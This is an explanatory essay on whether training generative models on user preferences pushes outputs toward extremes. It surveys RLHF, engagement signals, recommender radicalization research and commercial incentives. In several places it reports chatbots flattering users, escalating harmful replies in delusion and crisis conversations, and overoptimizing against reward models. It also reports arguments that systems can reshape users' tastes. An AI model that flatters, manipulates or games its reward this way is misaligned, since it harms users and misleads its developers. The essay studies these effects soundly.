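# Whether optimizing generative models on user preference drives escalation toward extreme outputs

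## Preference training, engagement feedback and what counts as escalation

A generative model produces new text, images or other media in response to a request, or prompt. Its developers first train it on a very large body of existing material. They then train it to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, choose over alternatives. This second step is called preference optimization. ChatGPT owed much of its early success to it, and companies that run image generators also use it.

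People like some output because it is vivid, flattering or arousing, so a model tuned on their choices might move, round after round, toward output that is more sexual, violent, inflammatory, flattering or emotionally intense. Some people think the optimization itself pushes the model that way. Others think users set the level and the model follows, or that the outcome depends on which feedback the developer collects and which safeguards surround the product. People on different sides often mean different things by "escalation", and a finding about one meaning may be very weak evidence about the others.

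### How a model learns from people's choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes preference training that starts with a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers repeat this many thousands of times. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe was standard when ChatGPT appeared, they used 33,000 prompts at this stage. People are too slow to judge every answer that training will generate, so developers then train a reward model on the human choices to score answers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number.

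The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more often people pick the higher one. For a prompt *x* and two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ with scores *r*:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

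The left side is the probability that a person prefers *y*₁. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for *y*₁ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The scores can show that people tend to prefer one answer to another, but not whether either is good. Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison may simply be the less incorrect of two wrong answers. Nothing in the formula makes scores rise with intensity, either. If people keep picking the milder answer, it gets the higher score.

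The developers then train the model to earn higher scores, at a price:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the version from which training began. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the reference model's answers exponentially by their reward. Developers want the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment. If the model is trained too hard against the reward model, its score keeps rising while its answers get worse, a failure known as overoptimization.

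Most preference training uses one of three methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization trains the model on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected answer, relative to the reference model. Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, keeps those the reward model ranks highest, and trains the model to imitate them.

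In the standard setup, each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. The reward can favor or punish an intense reply, but the objective has no term for where a conversation is heading. Developers rarely stop after one round of training, and leading models go through many. The usual advice is to collect each round's comparisons on answers from the current family of models, so people end up choosing between answers that their earlier choices helped to shape. The reference model that anchors training can also change between rounds. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a running average of the initial model and later stages of training as the reference. Repeated rounds of this kind make cumulative drift possible, and the direction of any drift depends on what people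 choose.

### What different kinds of feedback reward

Paid annotators compare answers under written instructions, so the developer has a large influence on which answers they prefer. Lambert describes contracts of about $500,000 for a small batch of data spread over six weeks, with long documents on priorities and corner cases. This feedback rewards answers that look better to annotators, including for reasons the instructions don't mention. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, tidy formatting and sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is still unclear whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

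Users give explicit ratings without written guidelines. A chatbot may put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, or show two answers side by side for the user to choose the better one. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each prompt, and its developers train on the one the user picks. These ratings reward outputs that satisfy users in the moment, and they come only from users who choose to click.

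An engagement signal is a record of behavior, such as continuing a chat, returning or reacting, that a developer treats as a sign of approval. Some of these signals, such as a heart emoji, are hard to distinguish from explicit ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly on hearts, which users gave to about one message in a thousand, often to an encouraging reply or a warm goodbye. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses denser data. It starts with 636 million likes, shares, favorites, dislikes and comments on a Chinese-language platform, trains a simulator of users' reactions, and uses the simulator as a source of reward.

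"Engagement" covers signals that can reward different behavior. A pleasant farewell can earn a heart reaction, but it should count as a failure under a signal that records whether the user writes back within ten minutes, which Meta has also used. A reply is also ambiguous in a way that a rating is not, since a person may write back out of delight or to correct a mistake. Anyone arguing that user feedback produces escalation therefore has to name the signal and show that more extreme output scores higher on it.

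### Picking from a catalog and making something new

Much of the older evidence on feedback and extreme content concerns recommendation systems and applies only partly to generative models. *Generative Recommendation* (2023) describes how traditional recommenders rank items that people have made, such as films on Netflix or videos on TikTok, show users the top-ranked ones, and use clicks to adjust later rankings. These systems can't recommend anything more extreme than what is already in the catalog.

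A generator is not limited to a list of existing items. It can produce an item slightly stronger than the last one, for a single user, on request. This removes a limit on how extreme outputs can become, but does not by itself make them more extreme. A generator also has constraints that a ranking lacks, since the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model's behavior and developers can train it to refuse.

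Recommender systems and generative models also differ in how much is known about users' reactions to an item. A platform may collect thousands of reactions to one video. A generated answer is usually new, so the reward model predicts its score from its resemblance to earlier answers, and this prediction is least reliable for unusual output. In an audit, a researcher can label a video once but has to sample a generator repeatedly to learn what it tends to produce.

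According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), the boundary between selecting existing items and creating personalized ones is blurring, and a platform can add generated items to its catalog and rank them alongside everything else.

### Four claims that share a name

Escalation here means that outputs move in one direction over time, becoming more extreme on a stated scale. The scale is needed because "more extreme" is otherwise only an impression, and a baseline is needed to tell what preference training contributed. People use the word for at least four different changes, each of which needs its own data.

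| Claim | What to measure repeatedly | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One round of training shifts the output | Answers to the same prompts, before and after | A model with the same training minus the preference signal |
| Successive versions drift | Answers to the same prompts, across many releases | Early versions, and versions that learned from other feedback |
| A single conversation intensifies | Every reply in the conversation | A conversation whose user stays at one level |
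| The user's own taste shifts | The same person's choices from a fixed menu, over weeks | Similar people who did not use the product |

The effect of a single round is the easiest to establish because the developer controls all the conditions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of one chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. As the weight rose, the tone became more cheerful while the length of answers hardly changed. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a similar design, giving identical prompts to original models and to copies with extra training in warmth. Such experiments can show that training caused a change, but not that a second and third round would continue in the same direction. Arguments about escalation often move carelessly from "training made it warmer" to "training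 makes it ever warmer".

Measuring drift across versions requires scoring every model on the same scale. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score from 1 to 10 how strongly each answer sought a relationship with the user. The average rose by 0.95 points a year. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 fixed messages to 102 models and counted the arguments for and against what the user was already inclined to do. Every model favored the user's side, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. Both results can hold because a model can become friendlier without becoming more one-sided, so a claim that chatbots are escalating has to specify the trait. Neither study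 separates the effect of preference training from that of other changes companies made over the same years, such as changes to the personality they wanted the product to have.

A model can behave differently under the same name, depending on when and how it is accessed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested two ChatGPT models on conversations about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience, using the chat window and the programming interface that researchers normally use. One model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the programming interface as in the chat window. When they tested the same interface two months later under the same model name, they found the opposite pattern of behavior. A trend line that mixes dates and access routes could therefore be misleading.

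Kirgis and colleagues also offer a scale for scoring a single conversation. Graders read 20 replies in order and mark each for eight behaviors, with a strength from 1 to 3. One of the eight is escalation, defined as a reply that "escalates the narrative or emotional tone". Each mark describes a single reply, so a trend appears only when the 20 replies are compared in order, and conversations with nearly the same average score followed quite different paths. The two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41 across the eight behaviors, so their disagreement could easily hide a modest rise.

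In a larger audit of 810 simulated mental-health conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that concerning chatbot behavior increased on average with turn number, most steeply when the simulated user showed mania or psychosis. The conversations followed four patterns: some stayed at low risk throughout, some climbed gradually, some jumped after the first turn and stayed high, and some rose and then recovered. Only the second group shows the steady climb that the average implies. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) suggests one reason chatbots handle such climbs badly, which is that exchanges are judged in isolation in most alignment data, so a gradual shift across many turns goes unnoticed.

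Changes in the user are the hardest to measure, because tastes change anyway. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose one possible baseline, which is how users would have shifted without interference from the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns a similar idea into a measure by calculating the distance between a person's expected preferences under two policies at each point in time, then adding up the distances. When preferences can't be observed directly, the fallback is to compare what people choose in a fixed situation.

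Two experiments come close to this standard. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, at one of five levels of relationship-seeking, and compared them with 1,506 people who talked to it once. At the start, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, yet the same versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. The users had changed in some way, but the experiment doesn't show that they had developed a taste for stronger output, because each participant stayed at one assigned level and could not ask for a higher one.

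Conlon and Schwardmann show why a comparison group is needed. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and recorded which way each person leaned beforehand. Their chatbot then raised 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Anyone reading only the transcripts would predict more extreme decisions, as did 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed. But compared with people who had no chat, participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The finding does not settle the question about taste, because one conversation about an investment is very different from months with a companion chatbot. It does show that the slant of a chatbot's text is not enough to infer how people change.

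### Changes that look like escalation

If a company relaxes a content rule, stronger material appears at once, with no change in what anyone prefers. Neutral prompts help distinguish a rule change from a change in the model's tendencies. If answers to ordinary requests stay the same and only borderline requests get fuller replies, only the rules have changed. Preference training can blur this distinction. Han and colleagues noticed that users seldom give hearts to refusals, so their reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. If a later version refuses less, the cause may be a company decision, a side effect of training, or both.

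Escalation may also come from what users write. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) tracks users' hostility toward chatbots. In conversations of at least twelve user turns, the rate of insults and threats rose from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth. Both figures come from the same conversations, so calmer users leaving early can't explain the rise. A chatbot that only matched its user's tone would seem to escalate as the user became more hostile.

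Tests with simulated users often program those users to escalate. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots go along with users who treat them as intimate companions, instructs its simulated user to keep escalating even after the chatbot objects, less directly if necessary. This is a sensible way to test how far a chatbot will follow a user, but it can't show whether the chatbot would have escalated without being pushed.

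Escalation can also be confused with collapse, a loss of variety in which output concentrates on a few high-scoring forms, whether extreme or bland. Early chatbots fell into stock openings such as "Certainly!", and Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course based on the textbook, lists these among the signs of overoptimization, along with repetition and hedging. In the most heavily optimized version of the Meta chatbot trained on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who had shown no sign of leaving. That fourfold rise in farewells would not count as an increase on any scale of sexual content, violence or anger. A study can distinguish collapse from escalation by measuring variety alongside average intensity. If the few surviving forms are also extreme, both have occurred.

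## The case that optimization pushes content toward extremes

The public worry that attention-driven systems lead people toward extremes comes largely from Zeynep Tufekci's newspaper essay *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018). After Tufekci, an academic who writes about technology, watched Donald Trump's 2016 rallies to check some quotations, YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. On a second account, she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and before long got left-wing conspiracy videos about secret government agencies and the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She wrote that viewers were never "hard core" enough for the recommendations and described the path as a rabbit hole.

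Tufekci had raised similar concerns a year earlier in a radio interview, WAMC's *How YouTube Is Changing Our Viewing Habits* (2017), but the essay made them famous. The essay's evidence was thin. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Tufekci herself wrote that good data was hard to come by. Researchers then ran audits to test the claim, and the results were mixed by the time Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) ran their own in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*.

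Tufekci compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. The diners' tastes adjust so that they want still more sugar and fat, and the managers reply that they are only serving what people want. Tufekci suggested that people are drawn either to content more extreme than what they started with or to incendiary content in general, but she didn't say which. The first preference would require recommendations to keep getting more extreme, while the second could be met by moving straight to incendiary videos and continuing to recommend them.

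### The argument step by step

The case for escalation in generative models combines claims that different people made, mostly about social media. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Companies rank content, or train models, on what holds people's attention, because attention earns them money.
2. People give more attention to stronger material, including material they say they dislike.
3. Ranking or training on attention therefore favors stronger material.
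4. What people see changes them, so that they come to respond to stronger material than before.
5. A company that holds back loses its audience to one that doesn't.
6. A generator can always make something slightly stronger than the last thing it made.
7. So output becomes more extreme, round after round, until something other than the optimization stops it.

The first three steps support only a limited shift, in which output rises to the strength that draws the most attention, or to the limit of what the rules allow, and then stops. Step 4 makes the escalation continue, because the level people respond to keeps rising. Steps 5 and 6 explain why companies don't stop the escalation and why it doesn't run out of material.

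### More engagement near the limit

The best-known support for the second step comes from Facebook's chief executive, whose company had reason to play it down. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a November 2018 note on how the company polices content, Zuckerberg (2018) wrote that Facebook's research suggested people engage more, on average, with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He wrote that the pattern held for almost every category, including photos close to the limit on nudity and offensive posts that fell just short of hate speech.

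Engagement rises as content becomes more provocative, up to the limit the rules allow. Moving the limit doesn't change this pattern. Suppose raters score posts for provocativeness from 0 to 10 and the company removes everything above 8. The most engaging posts left are those just under 8. Lowering the limit to 6 makes posts just under 6 the most engaging ones left. An author who wants attention still gains by going as close to the limit as possible, and a ranking system that rewards engagement still promotes the result. On a call with reporters, which Facebook (2018) transcribed, Zuckerberg said this pattern seemed to hold "regardless of where we set our policy lines".

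He proposed that Facebook train systems to detect borderline posts and show them to fewer people the closer they came to the limit, so that provocation would no longer bring a larger audience. A developer training a chatbot can do something similar by subtracting points from answers that come close to a limit. He was describing an incentive that could be fixed, so his account doesn't fit well with the claim that escalation is inevitable.

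The curve also has two possible explanations. People may respond to a post's intensity or to its closeness to what is forbidden. Lowering the limit from 8 to 6 would distinguish these explanations, because a post at 5.9 would be as intense as before but now just below the limit. If its engagement jumps, closeness matters. Facebook's parent company, Meta, loosened its content rules in January 2025. Engagement data from before and after would allow a version of this test in the other direction.

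The argument's weak point is the assumption that stronger content causes the extra engagement. Borderline posts may get more engagement because they come from better-known accounts or deal with more heated subjects, and Zuckerberg's passage on them describes averages without giving figures. A fair test would be to write the same post or chatbot answer at several strengths and show the versions to similar people. If engagement stayed flat or fell as strength rose, the second step would fail for that kind of content.

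Even if the slope is real, it's a slope in engagement, and most preference training uses ratings or comparisons. People told Facebook they disliked what they had clicked on, so training on what they said could have pushed content away from extremes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a platform that sincerely wants to please its users will go wrong if it treats what they do as proof of what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a randomized experiment on Twitter, found a gap between what users engaged with and what they said they wanted for political tweets. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the feed on X (formerly Twitter) still counts outrage as interest.

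### Making people easier to predict

Zuckerberg's curve takes people's tastes as given. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can gain by changing those tastes. If training rewards only the next click, the best policy is to offer what the person already likes. If it rewards clicks over months, the system can also get more clicks by showing a series of items that makes the person more predictable. Russell holds that people with more extreme political views are more predictable. On a World Economic Forum podcast he called polarization a by-product, since to the algorithm each person is "simply a click history".

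Carroll and colleagues, with Russell as a co-author, built a simulation in which this happens. Their simulated users choose between items at random, but lean toward the ones they value more. When two items appear equally often, the chance of picking the better one is

$$P(\text{better item}) = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$$

where Δ is the difference in value to the user, β measures how consistently the user follows their own taste, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. For a difference of 1, a user with β = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 does so 98% of the time. The simulation gives people with some tastes a higher β than others. It also assumes that people drift toward tastes they expect the system to serve well.

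The researchers then trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize long-run engagement. The long-run recommender scored higher on their measure (7.49 against 5.71) and shifted users' tastes into one region. Measured against users' original tastes, its recommendations scored about zero (−0.08, against 1.99 for the short-run recommender). The short-run recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

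This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not that real systems work this way, because the researchers placed the predictable regions themselves and chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentive. None of the regions represented extreme views, either. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, bases the link between predictability and extreme views on "common sense". Russell added that companies' secrecy prevents the large-scale experiments that could test the hypothesis, and on the podcast he described the available evidence as suggestive but not conclusive.

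The assumption that extreme users are more predictable could easily be wrong. Someone who watches only chess endgames is very predictable but not extreme in any worrying sense. Anyone with a platform's data could test the assumption by training one model to predict clicks, giving it equally long histories from moderate and extreme users, and comparing its errors on later clicks. If narrow tastes explain predictability and extreme views add nothing, then by this argument, optimization would reduce variety rather than cause escalation.

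Changing people may also be a poor way to get clicks. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Russell's passage and objects that people are hard to change. It argues that any gain in predictability would be lost in noise, and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing people's tastes from giving them new information. Someone who discovers a new channel will predictably click on its next video, even though their tastes haven't changed. A reply points out that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which suggests some planning beyond the next click.

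The time horizon matters even more for chatbots. Standard preference training scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't reward making the user easier to please next month. Russell's mechanism works only if a developer rewards something later, such as whether the person comes back. To test it, a developer could train one copy of a chatbot on immediate ratings and another on return visits over several weeks, then check whether the second copy's users became more predictable and whether they became more extreme. More extreme output alone wouldn't show that Russell is right, since Zuckerberg's slope could produce it without any change in the users.

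### Losing the audience by holding back

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argued before the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that competition would keep a company from stopping this escalation even if it wanted to. Attention is limited and advertisers always want more of it, so companies enter "a race to the bottom of the brain stem". By his account, as reported by InsideSources, they compete over whose algorithms best predict what will keep users there the longest. A company that shows milder material loses viewers and advertising income to its rivals. Every company might prefer that all of them hold back, but none gains by doing so alone. El and Zou (2025) also studied competition for approval in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained language models on the choices of simulated audiences.

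*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) presents an economic model in which competing platforms each choose how addictive to be. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but gives people who have joined more reason to spend another minute on it. When attention is scarce, time spent on one platform is taken from others, so more competition leads platforms to become more addictive. Restricting how much people use platforms can reverse this. So can letting platforms charge users, since a platform that relies on fees needs its service to be worth joining.

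Harris's argument fits free products funded by advertising much better than subscriptions, which many chatbot companies sell. Each reply uses computing time that the company pays for, so a subscriber on a flat fee who chats all night is less profitable than one who asks two questions.

The argument also assumes that stronger material keeps people. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models content that lengthens each session but repels users, so that they start fewer sessions. In one example, a competitor to Instagram switches to such content and becomes worse at attracting people. Instagram may still respond to the competition, but it doesn't have to make its content more extreme. It can show fewer ads instead, and may end up with more use than before.

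Legal scholars disagree about whether competition makes companies exploit users more or less. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) reviews work on dark patterns, which are designs that exploit users' biases. Some scholars think companies exploit users because, if they don't, "they will be replaced by competitors that will". Others blame too little competition, which leaves users without better alternatives.

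Harris's claim that competition drives escalation would be weaker if a milder product kept its users when a more extreme rival appeared at the same price and quality. Quality has to be held fixed in this comparison, because people who leave a cautious chatbot for a bolder one may be leaving because the bolder one works better. The claim would also be weaker if companies with secure markets escalated as fast as those under competitive pressure, since something other than competition would then be driving them.

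### No limit on supply

A recommender can only show what is in its catalog, and few people make content for a tiny audience. This scarcity works against escalation. Carroll and colleagues note that a taste is easier to satisfy when more content exists for it, so a system with little extreme content has an incentive to steer people toward moderate content, which is more plentiful.

A generative model can write a story for an audience of one. It can offer the reader several versions, some slightly stronger than the last and some slightly milder, and use the one the reader picks as the starting point for the next set. If the reader keeps picking stronger versions, twenty small steps can lead to a story they would have rejected if it had been offered first. Russell raised a related concern about politics, warning that language models can produce individualized disinformation on a huge scale.

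This escalation doesn't require further training, because the conversation carries the current level forward. Further training may dilute it, since a developer who trains one model on the pooled choices of millions of people gets a model closer to their average than to the level a single reader would reach after twenty steps. The argument is therefore strongest for products that remember each user or adapt to them separately. The developer of a chatbot also controls both the writing and the distribution of its answers, and so can lower the score of borderline answers directly, whereas Facebook had to discourage millions of people from writing borderline posts.

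The argument's weakest premise is that readers keep picking the stronger version. People who like spicy food don't generally want every meal to be hotter than the last, and a horror story can become so gruesome that it seems silly. A developer could test the premise by putting two buttons under each answer, one for a stronger version and one for a milder one, and recording the level each person chooses over several weeks. If most people settled well below the strongest level available, limited supply would not explain why they stopped there. If they kept choosing the stronger version until the model refused, that would support the argument. The result would depend heavily on habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. Without habituation, an unlimited supply would just bring people to the level they already liked sooner.

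## The cases that users set the level, or that the feedback signal does

If people already have a level they like, a system trained on their choices should find that level and stay there. Munger and Phillips (2022) make this kind of argument about political video in *Right-Wing YouTube*. They were responding to stories like Tufekci's, in which recommendations turn moderate viewers into extremists. An early version of their paper calls that explanation the "zombie bite" theory, in a passage that Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes.

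### An audience with nothing to watch

Munger and Phillips start with supply. A television program needs a studio, a crew and a large audience. On YouTube, one person with a laptop camera can produce an hour of political talk in an hour, and the recommendation system finds the scattered viewers who want it. They argue that the demand could have existed already. In their account, unemployment, isolation and a sense of powerlessness draw people toward the far right before they open YouTube, and older media offered these people little that matched their views. When the videos appeared, these people switched to them because they were closer to what they already believed.

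Viewing of far-right videos on YouTube peaked in 2017 and had been falling for about a year and a half when YouTube began to demote them in January 2019. Most of the later growth came from mainstream conservatives. The decline under the old recommendation system counts against the view that the system kept pushing viewers further out, but it doesn't prove that viewer demand drove the change. YouTube was also taking advertising money away from political videos in these years, which may have reduced the supply, and Munger and Phillips admit that outsiders can't fully separate viewers' interest from promotion by a secret algorithm.

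Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They found that automated accounts that followed only the recommendations watched milder videos than the real users they copied, and concluded that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. They want critics to look harder at the supply of problematic content and the demand for it, which may extend beyond any one platform. They cite Parler, a right-wing social network whose closure had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed, because users found it elsewhere.

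### The same argument for generators

Chatbot users choose content by asking for it, much as YouTube users do by searching or clicking. People who want erotica request it, and others rarely see it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults in roughly these terms. Meeting such requests is escalation only if the requests keep getting more extreme, and according to the demand account, most people's requests stay at roughly the same level.

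If users set the level, training on everyone's choices should pull the default toward whatever is popular, which is usually mild. Suppose 100 people read horror stories with gore levels from 0 to 10, and each picks the story closest to their favorite level. Sixty prefer level 3, thirty prefer level 5 and ten prefer level 9. A story at level 3 beats one at level 5 by 60 votes to 40, and one at level 9 by 90 to 10. A reward model trained on these votes scores level 3 highest, so the ten people who prefer level 9 have to ask for it.

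Readers' preferences can restrain the model only if readers have a favorite level of intensity. If people respond more and more strongly right up to the limit of what is allowed, as Zuckerberg said they do on Facebook, there is no majority who prefer milder outputs.

It also works only if each person counts once. Suppose each of the ten gore fans casts twenty votes for every one that anyone else casts. Level 9 then beats level 3 by 200 votes to 90. Products that learn from clicks and ratings get the most data from their heaviest users, so the average vote may differ greatly from the average user's taste. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on a related imbalance in social media, where a few prolific accounts post much of the extreme material. Researchers tested a feed that made these accounts less prominent, and people saw less toxic content without enjoying the platform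 less.

The best objection to the demand account comes from Munger, one of its authors. *The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger 2024) treats audience measurement as the key mechanism. YouTube's creators can't avoid seeing their likes, views and comments, and some of them adapt what they make. Munger now describes radicalization as "accelerated feedback between audiences and creators, radicalizing each other". In this account, what audiences have watched partly shapes their taste. The feedback could be even faster with a generative model, because a chatbot can adjust its next reply, while a YouTuber needs time to make another video.

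A defender of the demand account can answer that creators who adapt to their audience are still responding to demand. Munger proposed checking whether the comments on a channel's earlier videos predict the content of its later ones. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to find every point where a conversation becomes more intense and record whether the user or the chatbot escalated first. If it was nearly always the user, then demand led the escalation. This test works better for a single conversation than for a year of them, because a user may escalate first today because of what the chatbot wrote last month.

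### What extreme output costs a company

Harris argued that competition pushes companies toward stronger material. The commercial counterargument is that extreme output frightens the people a company depends on. OpenAI's erotica plan, which Altman announced in October 2025, is an example. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

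Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's retreat. Investors were alarmed after xAI's rival chatbot, Grok, generated illegal sexual images of children. OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was also wrong more than 10% of the time, so some minors would have gained access. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The adult-content feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

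Advertisers and app stores also give companies reason to keep chatbots from becoming extreme. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads from conversations that break its usage rules or that advertisers generally consider unsuitable. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* also rules out ads near the topics of health, mental health and politics. A conversation that turns extreme therefore stops earning advertising money. Apple and Google ban pornographic apps from their stores, and a chatbot removed from them would be much harder to get on a phone.

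ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that hostile posts may keep people looking at ads. Subscriptions and fan payments also make creators less dependent on advertisers. When YouTube stopped running ads on many far-right videos, their creators turned to donations from viewers. Munger and Phillips point out that this kind of income depends more on viewers' devotion than on audience size, and that one commentator, Jordan Peterson, had been making more than $33,000 a month from it. Taking away ad money deters people who make extreme content for profit much more than people who believe in it.

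Smaller companies also have less to lose. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who thought OpenAI might be trying to win users from niche services such as Replika, a companion app. After OpenAI withdrew, a futurist told Axios that less corporate companies would fill the gap with an AI equivalent of OnlyFans, a site where people sell mostly sexual material to subscribers. Niche products reach fewer people, mostly ones who went looking for them, so they matter less for the average user. But that doesn't help the minority, and Parler's closure suggests they will find another supplier.

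The commercial argument also applies much better to some kinds of extreme output than to others. Sexual images of children can bring prosecution, and a racist rant beside an advertisement can drive the advertiser away. Advertisers are unlikely to leave because a chatbot flattered its users too much. If companies escalate where they risk least, flattery and emotional intensity are more likely to increase than sexual or violent content.

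### Which signal, and from whom

The third position is that the same users can push a model toward stronger or milder output, depending on which feedback the developer records.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away. A host who refills a salad bowl runs no such risk. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. Every item has a probability *p* of triggering the impulse, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. After the thoughtful side has had enough, the user still watches this many more items on average:

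$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At *p* = 0.5 that is one unwanted item, and at *p* = 0.9 it is nine. Sessions get longer, as they would if the items had become more worthwhile. A developer can't tell from session length alone which has happened, so training on it could favor either kind of content.

Asking people what they want avoids some of this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences produced a feed with less angry and hostile content than the engagement-based one, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

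Whether the model can distinguish between users also matters. If it can identify the ten gore fans among the hundred horror readers, it can give them level 9 and everyone else their own favorite level. The average level of the stories then rises from 3 to 4.2 and stays there, though nobody's taste has changed. Anyone who measured only the average before and after personalization would see what looked like escalation.

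Developers can also shift the balance by accident. Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts on which to train Meta's character chatbots. Choosing prompts whose replies had low average scores worked poorly, because long conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty. This method gave role-play and romantic prompts four times their proper share, although no user had asked for more romance in the training data. The team instead chose prompts whose replies varied widely in score.

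Enforced limits may also explain some of the YouTube evidence that user demand sets the level. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots after YouTube's 2019 changes, which the company said had cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. They accept that their findings apply only to the later system. Those changes may be why recommendations were milder than users' own choices.

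### Training a model on its own output

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining an image generator on the pictures users pick drives it toward whatever users tend to prefer, even if nobody records the pictures they reject.

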